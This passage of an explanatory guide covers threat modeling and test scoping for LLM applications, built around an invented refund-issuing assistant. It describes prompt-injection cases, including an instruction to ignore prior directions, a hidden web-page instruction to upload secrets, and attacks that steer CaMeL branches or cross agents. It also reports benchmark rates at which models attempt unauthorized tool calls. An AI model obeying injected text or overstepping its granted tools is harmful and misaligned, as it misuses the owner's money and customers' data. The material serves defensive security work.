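# Threat modeling and scoping of security assessments for AI applications

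## The parts of an AI application and the decisions made before testing it

Threat modeling means working out, before an attack happens, how someone might attack a system and what they would gain. The resulting threat model records in writing what is worth protecting, who might attack it, by what routes, and what defenses are in place. In scoping, the next step, the system's owner and the testers agree on a scope, which is a written list of what the test covers and what it leaves out. Both practices are older than large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. LLM applications make both harder because an LLM takes in text from many parties at once, and the software around it may then act on the output.

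The organisation that builds and runs an AI application (the application owner) usually does not own the model inside it. It pays a model provider, the company that trains or hosts the model. The assessor, the person or team that tests the application with its owner's permission, therefore usually works on a system with at least two owners. The model is also only one part of that system. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes the prompts, document stores, memory, tool connections, monitoring and human operators in its definition of an LLM system, because text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an application that can write to a database.

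### An invented refund assistant

The running example is a refund assistant for an online shop. The assistant and its figures are invented, but the design is ordinary. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) lists customer support with order lookups and refunds among the most promising uses of AI agents, and OpenAI's *Function calling* includes a sample tool that issues a refund for a lost order.

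The assistant handles 300 tickets a day. It runs on a model that a third party provides and hosts. It reaches the shop's own systems through a service account (a login for software rather than a person), which can read all 40,000 customer records. It has five tools.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Fetches emails from the shop's support mailbox |
| `search_articles` | Returns passages from the shop's help articles |
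| `lookup_order` | Returns an order and the details of the customer who placed it |
| `issue_refund` | Pays money back, up to $200 per call and 60 calls an hour, with no daily cap |
| `send_email` | Sends an email from the support address |

### One request from start to finish

A customer opens a ticket saying that her kettle arrived cracked and asking for a refund. The application first assembles the context window, which is all the text and other input the model has available when it produces its next output. It starts with the system prompt, the application owner's standing instructions (handle refunds for this shop, be polite, pay only for lost or damaged goods). It then adds descriptions of the five tools, which are functions the model can ask the application to run. OpenAI inserts these descriptions into the system message, in a syntax it has trained the model on. The customer's message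 comes next. Any documents, images and tool results that arrive later go into the same window. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window holds up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in the company's current models.

The model now produces either an answer in prose or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the call might be `lookup_order` with the number of the kettle order. Nothing has happened in the shop's systems yet, because, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The application's code takes the arguments, runs the lookup, and sends the model a new request containing everything from the first one plus the tool call and its result. The cycle then repeats, perhaps with `search_articles` for the returns policy, `read_inbox` for a photograph she emailed last week,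 `issue_refund`, and `send_email` to tell her the money is on its way. It ends when the model produces an answer instead of another call.

The model receives a tool's description but never its code. Ordinary software enforces the $200 limit, so the limit holds regardless of what the context window contains about refunds. Tool results normally stay in the context window as the ticket goes on, so an email that `read_inbox` fetched early is still there when the model fills in the arguments for `issue_refund`.

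The refund assistant is an easier case than many because all five of its tools run on the shop's side. This is the common arrangement, but Anthropic also offers tools, such as web search, that run on its own servers. Its software can search, feed the pages to the model and search again before the application gets any response, so text from strangers can reach the context window without passing through the application owner's code.

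Retrieval means looking up documents and copying passages from them into the context window. Many applications do this automatically before the model produces anything. In the refund assistant, the model decides when to call `search_articles`, as it does with its other tools. That makes the assistant an agent, an application in which the model chooses a series of tool calls to reach a goal. Anthropic contrasts agents with workflows, where the programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in code. Someone planning a test can read every possible order of steps from a workflow's code, but for an agent they have to allow for any of the five tools being called in any order, as many times as the limits permit.

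### Prompt injection, and why instructions and data share a channel

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. NDTV's *Job seeker Cameron Mattis outsmarts AI recruiters with flan recipe trick* describes a harmless indirect case. Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any LLM that read it to include a flan recipe in its message. He then received a recruiter's message with a job opportunity and a complete flan recipe. He did this without access to the recruiter's software. In the refund assistant, a customer could try direct injection in a ticket, and anyone who knows the support address could try indirect injection by email.

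People define "prompt injection" differently, so a scope that only names it may leave two people counting different things. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules, though they acknowledge that one can be a means to the other. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, defines prompt injection more broadly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's definition includes any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including input from a legitimate user.

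Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a website visitor types a fragment of database language into a form and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that no equivalent fix works for LLMs because they do not process commands and data separately. An LLM predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, which include both the application's instructions and a stranger's email. David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority.

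Model providers wrap each stretch of text in role tags, which label it as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give these roles different weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these tags determine how the model represents the text internally. They trained probes (small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input) on identical web text in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of a tag. They then ran the probes over a short conversation about gardening. The tags made almost no difference to how the probes classified passages in the style of the model's reasoning. The probes gave these passages an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation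 as user text.

That conversation is one case on one model, gpt-oss-20b, but the same team has broader evidence from 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probes measured the least role confusion and 70% of the time when they measured the most.

The mixing of instructions and data is probably a result of how current models are designed rather than an unavoidable limit, though the design is deeply entrenched. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same internal space without enforced separation. The proof does not rule out prevention in models that enforce a separation. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes two small models trained with separate streams for the system prompt,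 the user's input and the model's output. They were more robust to prompt injection than single-stream versions, without any security training. However, the attacks came through the user's stream, and there was no stream for tool results, which is where a hostile email would arrive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem, with the caution "if attainable". Anyone planning a test of a hosted model in December 2026 should assume that instructions and data share one channel.

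It is harder to say how often attackers exploit prompt injection. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for the latest edition of its list of LLM risks. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean cases become public. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried it yet. Either way, OWASP advises designers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model can do when that happens.

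### What someone has to decide first

A security assessment is the process of determining how well a system meets specific security objectives. The definition comes from Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written for the US standards institute NIST. They distinguish testing, where assessors exercise the system and compare what it does with what it should do, from examination (studying documents, settings and logs) and interviewing. Before any of it they put a planning phase, which they call critical, to identify the assets, the threats against them and the controls that should stop those threats. For an application like the refund assistant the planning comes down to these questions:

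- What is worth protecting? The shop's money and the 40,000 customer records are obvious. The trust that customers place in mail from the support address is easier to forget.
- Which inputs are hostile? Tickets and incoming email, certainly. Whether help articles belong on the list depends on who can edit them.
- What can the tools do, given the permissions they actually have? One ticket concerns one customer, but the service account reaches everybody's records.
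- Who owns each part? The shop wrote the system prompt and the tools, the provider runs the model, and some other company may run the mail server.
- Who must consent to the test? The shop can give permission for its own systems and for nobody else's.
- What may the assessor see and touch? The answer can range from a customer's view of the chat window to the full source code, and someone has to say whether the test may move real money.

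The second and third answers appear as trust boundaries on a diagram of the system. A trust boundary is a line where data or control passes between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees.

Some of these answers are useful even if no test follows. David C defines the impact of prompt injection on a tool-using system as the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools, and a planner can work that out from a list of permissions. Small design choices also change the list. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in an argument the code already has, such as the order number for a refund. OpenAI offers this as a tip for making tool calls reliable, but it also prevents injected text from changing which order is refunded.

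### Why good testing cannot rescue a bad plan

Suppose the shop's planner assumes that the only attackers are abusive customers and writes a scope that covers only the chat window. A skilled assessor spends two weeks typing attacks into it, and the assistant refuses them all. The report is accurate, but the shop still doesn't know what happens when a stranger emails the support address. A more skilled assessor would have made the report more convincing but still wouldn't have tested email.

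An experiment by Ye and colleagues shows how much the choice of attacker can affect an assessment's results. Agents were asked to summarise a web page that hid an instruction to upload a file of secrets. An ordinary injection worked 0–2% of the time on every model but one, where it worked 26% of the time. When the page also contained fabricated reasoning in the style of the model's own, with the same task and file, the attack worked 56–70% of the time on all of them. Most of these models would have scored nearly perfectly if the test plan had included only the first kind of attacker.

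Scarfone and colleagues also point out that limited resources often narrow the scope of testing, while attackers can take as long as they need. They judge testing less likely than examination to find weaknesses in policy and configuration. The broad access of the refund assistant's service account is one such weakness. An assessor confined to the chat window might never learn that the account exists, though someone with the permission list would find the weakness in minutes.

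A good assessor who notices a gap halfway through will stop and ask for a wider scope, but that means doing more of the planning late. The mailbox may belong to another team, the mail provider may have its own rules about attack traffic, and the days already spent on the chat window can't be recovered.

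## Before language models: confused deputies, data flow diagrams and scoped tests (1975–2021)

The methods an assessor would use on the refund assistant come from decades of work on ordinary software, beginning with computers that many people shared. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave eight design principles for keeping the users of a shared computer out of each other's data. The two that matter most here are least privilege and complete mediation. Least privilege means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. More than forty years later, Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduced the page that lists the eight principles for a university course on computer security.

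The principle of least privilege limits the damage a program can do when it goes wrong, and it leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege. The refund assistant's service account violates this principle.

Saltzer and Schroeder add that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, since a check is only useful if the system can tell who is asking. They also wanted systems to refuse access by default. A mistake in a list of permissions usually stops someone from doing their work, and they complain, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions may let someone in without anyone noticing.

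### Hardy's compiler

A check can also follow its rules exactly and still let the wrong thing happen. The classic case, which gave the confused deputy its name, comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run.

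1. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare's programmers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they made the compiler record them in a file called (SYSX)STAT.
3. To let it write there, they gave the compiler "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.
4. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL.
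5. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
6. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the license and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

It is hard to say what Tymshare should have fixed. The compiler could have blocked debugging output to other directories, but users had good reasons to send it there. Blocking only SYSX would have stopped people with legitimate access to that directory from sending output there. Blocking only (SYSX)BILL would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and a programmer would have had to change the compiler whenever a new one was added. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong later, when someone else gave the compiler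 the license.

The two principles from 1975 only partly address this problem. The operating system did check the access, but against the compiler's permissions, which allowed the write. Least privilege would have protected the billing records by limiting the compiler's license to (SYSX)STAT, but a user could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file and wiped out the statistics.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

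The compiler had the rights of the user running it, plus additional rights from the license. It needed the license to write statistics and should have used only the user's rights to write debugging output, but it couldn't specify which rights to use because a request to open a file contained only the file's name. A user could therefore name a file they had no right to write to, and the compiler could write to it using the license. Security engineers use the term ambient authority for permission that a program can use merely by naming an object, regardless of who requested the action.

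Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. A request to open (SYSX)BILL on the user's authority would then fail, as it should. However, some applications needed more than two authorities, and resources other than files also needed protecting. The rule for when a program could open a file contained fourteen ANDs and ORs the last time Hardy wrote it down.

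His preferred solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had already defined as an "unforgeable ticket". A capability identifies an object and proves that whoever presents it may use that object. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging file. The compiler would present whichever capability matched the file it was writing. A user with no right to change the billing records would have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler, and typing the file's name would have no effect.

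The more common arrangement is an access control list, which records who may use each object. Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that such lists don't solve the problem. One answer is that the list for (SYSX)STAT must include the compiler, because the compiler writes statistics there. The system will therefore accept any request from the compiler to write to that file, even if a user prompted it.

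Hardy had a commercial interest in capabilities because he worked for Key Logic, which made an operating system built on them. He gives no measurements for his claim that such systems were usually smaller than those with access lists, but his diagnosis of the compiler doesn't depend on it. He also warns that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. Most software still checks a name against an account's permissions, so assessors still have to look for confused deputies, and an LLM agent with a service account is an obvious candidate.

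### Data flow diagrams

Hardy asked how anyone could foresee such problems. To foresee them, Microsoft had engineers draw a diagram of the system and then search the diagram for threats. Shostack (2008), who ran this process at the time, described it in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*.

Suppose that the shop, before it had an assistant, had an ordinary returns form on its website. A customer enters an order number, a bank account and a reason. The website saves the claim in a database, and an employee later approves or rejects it. A data flow diagram of this form has four kinds of element:

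- An external entity (a rectangle) is a person or system outside the designers' control, such as the customer.
- A process (a circle) is running code, such as the program that receives the form.
- A data store (a pair of parallel lines) holds data at rest, such as the database of claims.
- A data flow (an arrow) is information moving between the other elements, such as the customer's submission.

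Microsoft added trust boundaries to data flow diagrams, drawing them as dotted lines. A boundary belongs between the customer and the program that receives the form, because the customer can type anything and the program can write to the database.

Shostack recommends these diagrams because they are easy to understand and because they follow the data, which is how many attacks enter and move through software. In a diagram of Hardy's compiler, a file name would cross a trust boundary from a user to a program with more rights. That crossing would show the analyst where to look for a flaw, though it would not prove that one existed.

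### STRIDE

Once the diagram is finished, the engineers ask what could go wrong at each element. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) gave Microsoft's product teams six categories of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. The definitions below follow *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), which pairs each threat with the security property it breaks. The examples apply these definitions to the returns form.

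| Threat | Property it breaks | Definition | On the returns form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something else | A thief files a claim as another customer |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | An intruder changes the bank account on a saved claim |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have performed an action | A customer denies filing a claim, and the shop has no log that could settle it |
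| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to see it | A customer edits the claim number in the web address and sees a stranger's claim |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service to users | A script files so many claims that the form stops working |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining capabilities without proper authorization | A customer reaches the employees' page and approves their own refund |

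Hardy's problem appears in the 1999 memo under another name. A Windows server can take on a client's identity, and so the client's rights, before it acts for that client. This defense is confusingly called impersonation. Kohnfelder and Garg list a lack of impersonation as a cause of both information disclosure and elevation of privilege, because a client can then access anything the server can.

The memo stayed inside Microsoft for more than a decade. In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack nevertheless calls it revolutionary because it was the first to structure the search for threats. His own paper with Bruce Schneier, from around the same time, had presented experts' conclusions about smart cards. Readers could learn from those conclusions but got no procedure for examining a different system.

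Microsoft needed a procedure because most of the people doing the work were not security experts. In 2008 Shostack guessed that most practitioners there had received no more than two hours of threat modeling training in the previous few years. Many of them could make nothing of the advice to "think like an attacker". Brainstorming could work for experts, but even they might miss things or get different results the next time. Microsoft therefore moved to "STRIDE per element", in which engineers checked each type of element for a specified set of threats. For a data store that holds logs, they would consider repudiation, since an attacker might delete the evidence.

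Shostack's list covered the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issued updates, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it. When a reviewer asked for evidence that these approaches were the right ones, he answered that he claimed only that they were useful. He gave no figures for how many flaws the method found or missed, so the evidence for it is mostly that Microsoft used it for years on very large products. The method is still taught. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a chapter for a University of Wisconsin course, begins with learning STRIDE.

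### How penetration tests came to have a scope

In a penetration test, assessors imitate real attackers to find out whether they can get past a system's defenses. Much of this would be a crime without permission, so the agreement beforehand has to be precise. Practitioners wrote down conventions for these agreements, notably in the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES). Its *Pre-engagement Interactions* separates the scope from the rules of engagement, which cover how the assessors will carry out the test.

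Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to identify the authorised targets by network address and list the systems that assessors must leave alone, such as a payroll database too important to risk. The plan should also state unambiguously which activities are prohibited.

The number of addresses is a poor measure of the work in a test, even though addresses are a natural unit for testing a network. PTES gives the example of a customer who pays $100,000 for a test of 100 addresses, or $1,000 each. At the same rate, the assessor would get only $1,000 for testing one business-critical application, which takes much more work per address. Pricing a test of the refund assistant by address would cause the same problem if all five tools sat behind a single address.

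Every owner of a target has to give permission. When part of the network belongs to another company, Scarfone and colleagues say that company must usually consent in writing. PTES has the same rule for cloud services, and advises assessors to check who owns the mail server and the hardware under the web server. Testing should not begin until the customer has signed a "Permission to Test" document. The document states that testing can make systems unstable and frees the assessor from liability if the systems crash.

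The rules of engagement template by Scarfone and colleagues also has a place for halting criteria, for what the assessors will do if a test harms the network or a real attacker turns up, and for how testing will resume. They advise assessors who find an intruder to report it at once and stop testing the affected systems while the organisation responds. Anyone who wants to depart from the rules needs specific permission, normally in writing.

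Assessors may also have to prove that they reached sensitive data. PTES suggests a screenshot of a database's structure and file permissions, which would let an assessor show access to the shop's customer records without copying any.

Scarfone and colleagues make thinking about threats part of planning, whereas *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES) puts threat modeling third, after the pre-engagement work and intelligence gathering. An assessor who follows the PTES order may have a signed scope before anyone has modeled the system. If the threat model then points to a mailbox outside the scope, PTES requires a new signed statement of work before the assessor can test it.

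### The first threat models for machine learning

By 2019 Microsoft also had to protect products that relied on machine learning, many of which classified things, such as whether an email was spam. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) added eleven threats to the company's existing method. Three kinds of attack are central to the list.

Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. An attacker might submit antivirus software as malware until the model learns to flag it. Marshall and colleagues called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because developers lacked standard ways to detect it and depended on unvetted public datasets. They therefore included training data and the systems that store it in the threat model.

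An evasion attack changes the input and leaves the model unchanged. For example, coloured light on a stop sign might keep a self-driving car from recognising it. In model theft, an attacker sends many legitimate queries and builds a copy of the model from the answers. Suggested defences include rounding the model's confidence scores so that each answer reveals less about the model.

It was unclear how well the older methods covered these attacks. In *Threat Modeling Thursday*, Shostack (2020) did not expect analysts using STRIDE to discover evasion without special training, but he still found diagrams useful. A companion document from Microsoft described an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image and needs no special privileges. When Shostack sketched the system, he saw that the attacker would need permission to write the altered image back to the hospital's data store. He thought it was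 still an open question how to scope such an analysis.

Practitioners were starting to study attacks on machine learning systems. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* describes a tester who built a system called Husky AI and drew a threat model diagram to find attacks to try on it. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reports that the company and the research organisation MITRE released a framework of attacks on machine learning for security analysts in October 2020, with contributions from 11 organisations.

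None of the eleven threats in the 2019 guidance involves a model that reads a stranger's text, then chooses which of its owner's tools to run. Marshall and colleagues asked reviewers to identify harmful actions that a model or product could take, but their examples are mostly wrong classifications and leaked data. They also advised developers to define a well-formed input and reject everything else. That is reasonable for a model that expects measurements in a fixed format, but an assistant that answers email has to accept ordinary prose. Shostack had raised the general problem in 2008, noting that confirming that data is a valid email message makes it trustworthy only for some purposes.

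The closest thing to prompt injection in the guidance is "neural net reprogramming", in which a specially crafted query makes a model perform a task its creator did not intend. Marshall and colleagues treated it as abuse by someone with access to the service, such as a third party using a facial recognition system to make deepfakes. They recommended stronger access control and closing the offender's account. But a stranger who emails the refund assistant has no account to close, and the model may read that email while handling an innocent customer's ticket.

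## Prompt injection makes the model a confused deputy (from 2022)

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted an example in which he asked GPT-3, OpenAI's commercial language model, to translate a passage from English to French. The passage was an instruction to ignore the directions above it and output "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning that the passage might contain tricks and that the model must not listen to them, but GPT-3 gave the same output.

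Simon Willison, a software developer, named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He took the name from SQL injection because developers were building GPT-3 applications by joining their instructions and a user's text into one string. He hoped for a similar fix, with one parameter for the instructions and others for the data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate parameters, and that injection through the data parameter still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought the fix was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architecture then in use.

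Other proposed fixes did no better. Goodside tried quoting the passage as a formatted string, but Brian Mastenbrook found an attack that seemed to get past the quotation marks. Some people suggested using a second prompt to check for injections, so Marco Buono wrote an input that told the checker to report none. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

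Microsoft's 2019 guidance mostly concerned models that might give a wrong answer. After September 2022, assessors had to assume that anyone whose text reached the context window might be controlling the output. A recruitment startup was embarrassed when its Twitter bot threatened to overthrow the president. The refund assistant could do more harm because it can pay people, whereas the bot could only tweet.

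### Who the deputy is in the refund assistant

The parts of Hardy's compiler story have close counterparts in the refund assistant.

| Part of the pattern | Hardy's compiler | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The model, together with the code that runs its tool calls |
| Authority it holds | A license to write to any file in one directory | The service account, the refund tool and the support mailbox |
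| Who supplies the misleading text | A user of the compiler | A customer with a ticket, or anyone who emails the support address |
| The misleading text | The name of the billing file | An instruction in ordinary prose |
| What that person has no right to do | Write to the billing file | Issue refunds or read other customers' orders |

The service account is a clear case of ambient authority, because an order number is all `lookup_order` needs, whoever wanted the lookup.

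Unlike in Hardy's case, the attacker need not be the person using the program. A stranger's email can enter the context window while the assistant is looking for the kettle customer's photograph.

People also disagree about which component is confused. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says it is the model. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, treats the model as an untrusted parser and faults the software that runs whatever the model outputs. Both descriptions are accurate, since the model holds no credentials and the software makes no choices. But the second is more useful to the shop because its programmers can change the software.

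### The NCSC's case for limiting the damage

David C argued in December 2025 that engineers can't fix an LLM the way they can fix an ordinary confused deputy, because an LLM doesn't separate instructions from data. Training a model to prioritise its owner's instructions, or marking which text is data, can make attacks harder, but he expects some risk to remain. He therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do. An LLM may not suit a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

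The limits should come from deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, whatever the model outputs. David C also recommends logging tool calls, since attackers will probably need several tries and the failed calls may reveal them early. He is wary of filters that block known phrases because attackers can always reword their attacks.

He likes a simple rule from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the person who suggested the rule said it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

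With the refund assistant, for example, a customer may look at her own orders and ask for a refund but not approve one. Under the rule, the assistant would lose `issue_refund` as soon as it read her ticket, and an employee would have to approve the payment. The shop could accept that, or keep the tool and put a check in front of it.

The NCSC argument depends on how current models work, so it would weaken if providers shipped models that enforced a separation between instructions and data. David C gives no measurements of the remaining risk and leaves open whether it might become small enough to ignore.

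### Capability gating and per-call authorization

Two kinds of check can limit tool use, and developers often confuse them. Capability gating decides in advance which tools a model may call. "Capability" here means an ability, not one of Hardy's unforgeable tickets. Per-call authorization checks each tool call, with its actual arguments, against a policy before it runs.

The refund assistant has capability gating because the shop gave it only five tools. Gating determines whether the assistant can issue refunds, but not whether it should pay $180 for this order on this ticket. Checking the format of the arguments doesn't determine that either, since an attacker's order number has the same format as any other.

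Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, audited three widely used toolkits for building agents. He read specific versions of their public source code to find out whether anything between the model's output and the action checks the argument values and refuses by default.

- LangChain and its companion LangGraph look up the tool by name, generally check the shape of the input, and run it. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value can't reliably block it.
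- LlamaIndex also looks up the name and runs the tool with the model's arguments. If the name doesn't exist, the model gets an error message and nothing registers as a security event.
- The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services, has a list of permitted actions and uses keys with restricted permissions. Within those limits it forwards the model's choice of amount, customer and payment.

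By default, all three had capability gating but no per-call authorization. Developers can add it, and LangChain and LlamaIndex also let them require human approval. Mellafe Zuvic did not audit Stripe's remote server, which may have further checks, and he reports no formal vulnerability in any of the products. The toolkits leave per-call authorization to the application owner, so an assessor should ask whether the owner has added it.

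He also demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's in a mock payment system. LangChain's normal code applied the change. Because he wrote the malicious call himself, the demonstration is evidence about the toolkit, not about how often models produce such calls.

### How often models attempt unauthorized calls

For that, Mellafe Zuvic used results from a companion benchmark of 27 models. The attacks were "task-aligned", meaning that the injected text presented the unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. The average attempt rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. These rates measure attempts rather than breaches, since the test environment blocked every real effect. An application that checked each call could have a high attempt rate and lose nothing.

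Individual models varied widely around these averages. Two of the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, made the attempt every time. The flagship gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did, but some other flagships had high rates. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups, and he sorted the models by cost and suitability for high-volume work, without knowing which ones companies use. Still, a shop handling 300 tickets a day has an obvious reason to pick a cheap model.

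Separate tests compared task-aligned text with a crude demand for the same action, and the wording made a large difference. With task-aligned text, the rate rose from 0.283 to 1.000 for glm-4.7 and from 0.027 to 0.459 for mistral-large. An assessor who tried only crude demands on mistral-large would have reported that it was nearly safe. For Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, the rate in Spanish fell from 0.240 to 0.040, possibly because the model handled the test's tool format badly. All these comparisons used one author's attacks, one delivery route and single-turn conversations.

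### Checking each call before it runs

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is a program between the model and the tools. It applies these rules to each call:

1. The tool must be on the policy's list.
2. Any restricted argument, such as a bank account, must have a value on an approved list.
3. A payment must be a finite number between zero and a set ceiling.
4. An action that needs protection against repetition must come with a trusted key, which the application supplies.
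5. If any check fails or produces an error, the program denies the call.

No model takes part in the decision, and none of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise, text that corrupted the call could also corrupt the policy.

ScopeGate blocked the payout change that LangChain had applied. It also allowed none of 48 prepared bypass attempts, which included misspelled tool names and lookalike characters. These attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which refused only amounts above a ceiling. It let through the special value NaN ("not a number") because NaN is never greater than any ceiling. In an adaptive test, another model received the reasons for each denial and tried again for 40 rounds. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. The other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones. In a further test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate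 calls.

Those results are good, but the tests were small, and the person who built the gate also chose most of the attacks. Ten legitimate calls are weak evidence of how often the gate would obstruct a busy shop. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that the gate contains the consequences of injection but does not prevent it.

The refund assistant would also need a more elaborate policy than a payout account. A merchant might have one approved account, but the shop has thousands of valid orders. When a ticket opened, the shop's software could load that customer's order numbers from its own database and refuse refunds on any others. A stranger's email could then no longer trigger a refund on the stranger's order. But a dishonest customer could still claim that an intact kettle was cracked, and a list of approved orders can't show whether that is true. The published algorithm also keeps no running total,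 so a series of refunds, each under the ceiling, would all pass.

### Where the analogy with the compiler breaks down

Capabilities could fix Hardy's compiler because its code already specified which output was statistics and which was debugging. In an LLM agent, an attacker can manipulate the step that determines what a request is for. Suppose the refund assistant held one capability for the kettle customer's order and another for a stranger's order. An injected email might make the model present the wrong one, and the system would accept it as genuine. The application could limit what a hijacked agent can reach by giving it only the capabilities for the current ticket, but the agent could still use those for the wrong purpose.

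### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is the best-known attempt to adapt the old remedy. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

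Willison's design had a flaw. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model's plan doesn't change, but the document goes to the attacker.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the newer system deals with this:

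1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anything has fetched the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The quarantined model extracts Bob's address from the notes when the program needs it.
4. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the notes. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these tags, which are CaMeL's "capabilities", record where a value came from and who may read it.
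5. Before the email goes out, a policy written in code examines the call, its arguments and their tags. If the address isn't a trusted one, the system can block the email or ask the user.

CaMeL's capabilities are labels attached to data, unlike Hardy's, which a program presented to gain access. The two serve related purposes, because CaMeL's interpreter can use the labels to check where an argument came from, and the models can't rewrite them.

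CaMeL assumes that the user is trustworthy, but the shop cannot assume this of its customers. The shop would have to use its standing instructions as the trusted request and treat the ticket as untrusted data. The program might extract an order number, look up the order, have the quarantined model judge whether the item arrived damaged, and issue a refund if the answer is yes. A hostile email could not add a second refund to that program, but it could change the model's answer from "no" to "yes". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and does not count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, but the shop would still lose the money.

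They also found that the guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The database contained an injected instruction. The notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so its privileged model read the instruction and emailed the details to an outside address. The team fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

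### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

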